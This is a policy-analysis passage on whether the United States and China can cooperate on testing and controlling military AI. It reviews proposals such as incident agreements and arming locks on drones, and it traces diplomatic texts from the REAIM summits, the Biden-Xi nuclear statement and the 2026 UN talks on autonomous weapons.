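Imbrie and Kania argued in a 2019 policy brief for CSET that the great powers should cooperate on AI safety even as they compete. Like the *PLA Daily*, they feared unpredictable interactions between rival AI systems and a rush to deploy untested ones. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a shorter version of the argument, describes a hypothetical case in which Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, gets lost and enters another country's waters. Better navigation tests in Russia would then benefit that country.

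Under the article's proposal, American, Chinese and Russian experts would begin by agreeing on common definitions. That is a sensible start because *kekong* has several meanings. The experts could then move on to standards for checking autonomous vehicles and shared methods of testing AI, and their militaries might eventually join the talks.

Horowitz and Scharre drew on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both accepted that a war might happen but wanted it to result from a decision, not an accident or misunderstanding. Drones make an unintended war harder to avoid in places such as the South China Sea. A ship's captain can follow an order to defend the country's claims without starting a war. In 2021 no AI could understand such an order. Language models now can, but nobody should assume without testing that a drone would apply it correctly in a crisis. If the drone fired, the other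 side could not tell whether anyone had meant it to.

One practical proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their warships and arranged regular consultations. A modern version might require that drones in disputed areas never fire first. Rivals could verify this more easily than they could verify testing, because they can observe a drone's behavior but cannot inspect its code.

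Such a rule would also give each side a new reason to test its drones. A shot caused by a software fault would look exactly like cheating, so a state with unreliable drones could not keep the agreement even if it wanted to. Each side would then depend on the other's testing as well as its good faith.

A ban on patrol drones firing first would probably not survive a war. Before World War I, the law on capturing merchant ships assumed that a warship could safely approach and stop them. Submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so they ended up sinking ships without restriction. CNAS concludes that rules fail when breaking them brings a large enough advantage. Obeying the ban would put a drone at little disadvantage in peacetime but at a large one once its owner expects to fight.

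### What a shared test gives away

Advocates of cooperation concede the main objection, that better testing could make a rival's weapons more effective. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that a government would have to decide whether it had more to fear from an adversary's reliable AI or from its unsafe AI. In the game's terms, the government has to work out the sign of *s*. The sign is easier to determine for a warning system than for a drone that patrols in peacetime and attacks in war.

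Sharing can also expose the weaknesses of the state that shares. If American testers gave China the images they use to test the recognizer, along with its score on each, Chinese officers would learn whether snow, netting or inflatable tanks fooled it best and could use that to plan their camouflage. The testers could instead share only their procedures, such as how many trials they run, who can decide that a system has failed and what counts as an incident. The Defense Department already publishes some of this in its 2024 manual on operational testing. But a method that reveals less also gives the rival less help in finding faults in its own systems.

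In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether joint projects would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create openings for sabotage. They found it easier for rivals to cooperate on ways of verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on joint testing or shared computing facilities.

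Testing is harder to share partly because a good tester tries to get a system's best possible performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, significantly improved performance on many tasks. A rival that learned such a technique from a joint test could use it to make its own models more capable. A developer could also use a precise measure of a dangerous ability as a target. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release as the strongest point of agreement between the United States and China. The two countries may find it easier to agree that each should run such tests than to share their methods.

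More reliable autonomous systems could also encourage states to use them more. Suppose a patrol drone starts a dangerous incident once in 1,000 flights and its owner flies it 100 times a year, which averages one incident every ten years. If shared methods made the drone ten times safer but the owner responded by flying it 2,000 times a year, there would be one every five years. This objection is strongest where unreliability limits how often a military flies the drone, and weaker where the military will fly it anyway, as the second row of the game assumes.

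*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading state shares some of its technical discoveries and the state behind it gives up one kind of technology in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. For the United States and China, the difficulty would be finding discoveries that the leader could share without losing too much and that the other side wanted enough to give something up.

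### Locks on nuclear weapons

Advocates most readily cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. The lock addressed a real danger. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower had authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, and that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

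The accounts differ on how much the United States shared. CSET's article says only that the United States developed the locks and offered to share them. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Neither account describes the United States handing over finished locks. Bucknall and colleagues write that the exchange was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

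The game helps explain why a state might give such a design away. Suppose a rival in the second row would gain 2 from a lock that costs 3 to develop, so it does not build one. If a gift of the basic design cuts the cost to 1.5, the rival gains 0.5 by building the lock and does so in its own interest. The giver gains 2 from the rival's safer weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. This works only because the rival already wants control over its own weapons and the giver benefits from that control.

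A military drone could require a code before it arms itself, or disarm if it leaves its assigned area. The design could be public as long as each country kept its own codes secret, because good cryptography remains secure even when others know how it works. China's leaders worry about disloyal officers, so they would have their own reasons to want such safeguards. The United States would lose little by explaining them, because they would not help a drone find tanks.

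Locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons serve governability more than reliability. They did not make warheads more accurate, and a similar lock on a drone would not stop its target-recognition software from wrongly flagging civilian vehicles during an authorized attack. Engineers can fix that only by improving the software, and much of what they learn would also help it find tanks. The nuclear precedent therefore supports sharing ways to prevent unauthorized attacks much more strongly than sharing ways to make authorized ones accurate.

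## What have the United States and China been willing to agree on?

Washington and Moscow could each build locks for their own nuclear weapons without signing anything, but most cooperation on military AI would need a text that both sides accept. Since 2023 the United States and China have had at least eight chances to accept one. If they share an interest in reliability, they should at least be able to endorse the same vague sentence about testing, and they did so once, in The Hague in February 2023.

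Refusals are harder to interpret. A government that turns down a document containing 20 principles may dislike only one of them, or it may accept them all and still not want such documents to exist.

| Text | United States | China | On testing and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Warns against adopting AI without enough testing |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Testing within well-defined uses; ability to deactivate |
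| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human control over nuclear decisions and the steps around them |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted no | Not among the five that voted no | Three days of talks in 2026 |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Risk assessments and robust testing |
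| UN experts' report on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Human judgment and control; "reliable" deleted |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Did not block | Did not block | None yet; states are to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |

### A declaration in the Pentagon's words

The US government launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the Hague summit, and 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration has no legal force. It asks states to give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and to test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). It also says states should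 be able to respond to unintended behavior, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system.

This wording is almost the same as that of the principles Mark Esper adopted for the Defense Department in 2020. The declaration adds one useful point, that states should check whether software that keeps learning in service has lost any critical safety features. Like Esper's principles, it sets no error rates, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it.

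The declaration does not require states to agree on definitions. In its commentary, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the endorsing states recognize that people interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" in a range of ways. China could therefore have signed without giving up its own narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon. It had already asked other countries in 2021 to improve reliability, train operators and avoid premature use, so it is unlikely to have stayed out because it opposed testing. A likelier reason is that signing would have meant accepting the Pentagon's wording as the starting point for everyone else's rules.

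The February 2023 version of the declaration asked states to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The US government dropped this clause before reissuing the declaration that November, but nearly the same words reappeared in Seoul a year later and caused trouble there.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

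The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by the Netherlands. The document recognizes that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, but also that "premature adoption without sufficient research, testing and assurance" may cause inadvertent harm. This is the closest the two governments have come to a joint statement on reliability. The agreement is modest, because a government can accept that too little testing is dangerous and still consider its own testing sufficient.

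In Seoul, more than 60 countries endorsed a 20-point Blueprint for Action. China did not, and Just Security reports that it objected mainly to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Its refusal therefore provides almost no evidence of how much China values reliability in drones or targeting software.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed on 5 February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Its 20 principles included risk assessments, robust testing and training. They asked states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 states, including 24 of NATO's 32 members but not Poland,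 the three Baltic states or the United States.

Some of the hesitation had little to do with AI. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that, according to delegates, tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Those tensions may explain why a few allies did not sign, but they do not explain why China didn't.

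Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate spoke in favor of openness, exchanges and practical cooperation. It also summarizes an article by Jin Liang of the *Beijing Daily*, who attributed the US refusal to strategic reasons for avoiding binding international rules. But the A Coruña text was not binding, and in it REAIM (2026) invited "all stakeholders" to start putting the earlier summits' principles into operation.

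According to BTW Media, Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", arguing that countries support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules. That fear may explain the pressure on weapons programs, but it doesn't explain refusing to sign very well. A state that endorsed the document could still have fielded any weapon it liked, so it would have lost nothing to a rival that stayed out.

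A better explanation, at least for the United States, is that it feared what a non-binding text might lead to. It had made this argument at the United Nations a few months earlier. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The new resolution authorized three days of talks in 2026 and a summary of what countries said. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected that this risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance. By that reasoning, a government that tests its own weapons carefully could still oppose even a discussion of testing.

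### The sentence on nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, but this does not commit either country to anything specific.

China had refused the nuclear language in Seoul only two months earlier, but the Lima sentence is narrower. The Seoul text covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would include the software that reports an incoming missile and the network that carries the order to fire. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so China could let AI run much of its early-warning system and still comply. The Lima sentence also came from the two presidents, whereas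 the Seoul wording came almost directly from the draft US declaration. Either difference could explain why Xi agreed.

The two countries could agree on nuclear command more easily than on conventional weapons, mainly because neither leader had to give up anything he wanted. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and the Chinese Communist Party, which demands absolute control over the PLA, does not want to let a machine start a nuclear war. Each side would have kept the decision for its leader anyway, but each also benefits if the other does the same. That mutual interest should survive a conventional war, when both would have even more reason to fear an accidental launch.

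A similar promise about conventional weapons would require both countries to give up some military capability, because missile defenses and jammed drones may have to fire without a person's approval. The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much supervision is enough. The nuclear promise avoids both problems because it concerns one decision by one leader, and the governments can promise that a person will make that decision without defining AI.

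The statement has no provision for verification, and adding one would be difficult. Inspectors would need to learn who can send a launch order and which computers and cables carry it. An enemy could use the same information to block the order, so neither military would let them look. Even full access could not confirm lasting compliance, because engineers can change the software after the inspectors leave. A leader who approves all of the software's recommendations would also still be formally in control. The promise depends, too, on the leaders who made it, and Biden left office nine weeks later. A US statute, such as the nuclear clause in the Senate committee's defense bill, would at least bind his successors.

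The sentence is about governability and sets no standard for reliability, though a leader's control does little good if the warnings are unreliable. Suppose early-warning software examines 100,000 heat signals a year and wrongly reports one of them as an attack. As long as nobody attacks, every alarm is false, which is the extreme case of the recognizer's problem on the district's roads. About once a year, a leader would have a few minutes to decide whether an alarm was real, and human control would prevent a war only if the leader had good reason to doubt it.

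Some governments want to address AI's role in much more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee considered a draft resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons.

### What the UN talks agreed about autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons each year by large majorities. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, reported 156 votes in favor of that year's resolution. The latest total is 163, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the General Assembly cannot make a treaty bind states that refuse to join. The states with most of the weapons prefer to negotiate in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus,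 so any one of the 128 parties can block them.

The Geneva talks produced more common ground on substance than the summits did. By December 2025, the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional draft under which states should carry out "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations" of autonomous weapons. Other measures in the draft would limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. States would also need internal procedures for investigating incidents that might have broken the law of war.

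The draft's provision on stopping a weapon is closer to American policy than to China's 2021 call for "human suspension at any time". Under this provision, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. A jammed drone that shut itself down after 40 minutes could satisfy this even if nobody could recall it.

The draft would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This is related to reliability but different from it. A commander who used the recognizer on the district's roads could predict that about half its flags would be wrong, so the weapon would be predictable but still unfit for the job. The draft's separate rule on distinguishing civilians from military targets would have to exclude it.

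In 2025 the United States and China joined Israel and Russia in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They pointed out that the word is in the group's mandate and title. It also suits states that want a narrow scope, although the December draft includes weapons used only to damage objects.

In September 2026 the group's chair recorded a further understanding that closely resembles US policy, according to the United Nations transcript. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and not a particular group. The swarm that lost sight of the ten tanks would therefore count as autonomous from the same moment under the Geneva understanding as under Directive 3000.09.

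Not all NATO members fully support the text. Türkiye, which endorsed the A Coruña document, said for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. It also denied that the references to human control require constant, direct control over a weapon.

### When reliability itself was in dispute

Until 2026, the open disagreements were mostly about nuclear language, definitions and legal force. In the September session, diplomats argued over the word "reliable".

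Reliability had already disappeared from the December 2025 draft, and in January some participants complained that "previously agreed language on predictability, traceability, and reliability" was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. It must have returned during the year, because the US and Russian delegations then had it removed. According to the Washington Post, as summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and struck out a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed session. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters, had separately heard from two diplomatic sources that the United States and Russia were proposing late deletions.

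The same revision removed a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch, cited by IANS, also said that the final report no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, or explainability and traceability. Dropping "design and development" matters for reliability because faults are cheapest to fix before troops have the weapon. Still, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

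Neither Washington nor Moscow gave the Post a reason. The US government does seem to want reliable weapons, since Trump had ordered agencies to adopt reliable AI three months earlier and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests. It more likely objects to letting an international text set the standard. According to ThePrint, the United States argues that existing law is enough. That law does not require a weapon to be reliable as such. A missile that often fails to explode can be lawful, as long as its users attack lawful targets and take proper precautions. A treaty that required reliability could turn an ordinary malfunction into a breach, and the states negotiating it had not agreed on how reliable a weapon would have to be.

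This objection is partly right, because "reliable" means little without stated conditions and a threshold. But the delegations could have added "under the conditions of intended use", or let each state set its own threshold. Instead they deleted it, which suggests that they wanted no obligation at all. US officials may also have become more tolerant of unreliable weapons, as Hegseth's January strategy implies, but Trump's order came after that strategy.

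China does not appear in these accounts as a supporter of the deletion. Its state news agency publicized the affair in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"), which repeated the Post's findings for Chinese readers, including the point that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to the deleted ones. The article is evidence that Beijing likes to see Washington embarrassed on this subject, but not that Chinese diplomats defended the word in the talks.

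In the only known dispute over reliability itself, the United States and Russia opposed a majority of other states. No public account describes the United States and China disagreeing about whether military AI should be reliable.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States met again in Geneva in November to decide whether to start treaty negotiations, which Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Stop Killer Robots estimated that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

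The campaigner Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the drafters had bracketed its main parts as disputed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, under the text, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions were gone, reportedly because Russia objected, and states had only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

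Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes the Guardian's assessment that this instrument "may not carry any legal obligations". According to ABC News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, so he has reason to blame those who prevented one, but the other reports also single out Russia and the United States. China's part is harder to judge because, under the consensus rule, one objection is enough to block a text, so any other state that dislikes it can keep quiet and let Russia take the blame. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on some autonomous weapons, but the rule meant that it never had to show whether it would accept a broader ban.

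### Talking to each other

The United States and China have seldom discussed AI risks bilaterally. They held their first high-level talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, as Dou reported for The Washington Post, but reached no binding agreement. Neither appears to have announced talks devoted to military AI in 2025 or 2026. Their diplomats met on the subject mainly at multilateral meetings in A Coruña and at the UN.

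A more general channel might help. Hegseth wrote in November 2025 that he and China's defense minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military-to-military channels to keep problems from escalating. He did not mention AI, but officers could use such a channel to explain that a drone had malfunctioned. The other side might not believe them, but it would be more likely to if the two militaries had already agreed on what a malfunction report must contain, such as the drone's last orders and the time it lost its link.

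Unofficial dialogues have tried to prepare that sort of agreement. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. They have also suggested that the two governments exchange principles for testing military AI and notify each other of exercises that use it. The participants cannot commit their governments, although some, such as the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, once held senior posts.

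Notification is probably the easiest of these proposals to adopt. A military that announces an exercise with drones reveals little that satellites would not show anyway, and its rival can check the announcement against what it observes. Exchanging testing principles would address reliability more directly, but neither side could tell whether the other followed the principles it shared. The United States already publishes many of its own, so China would gain little from an exchange unless it also wanted to reassure Washington.
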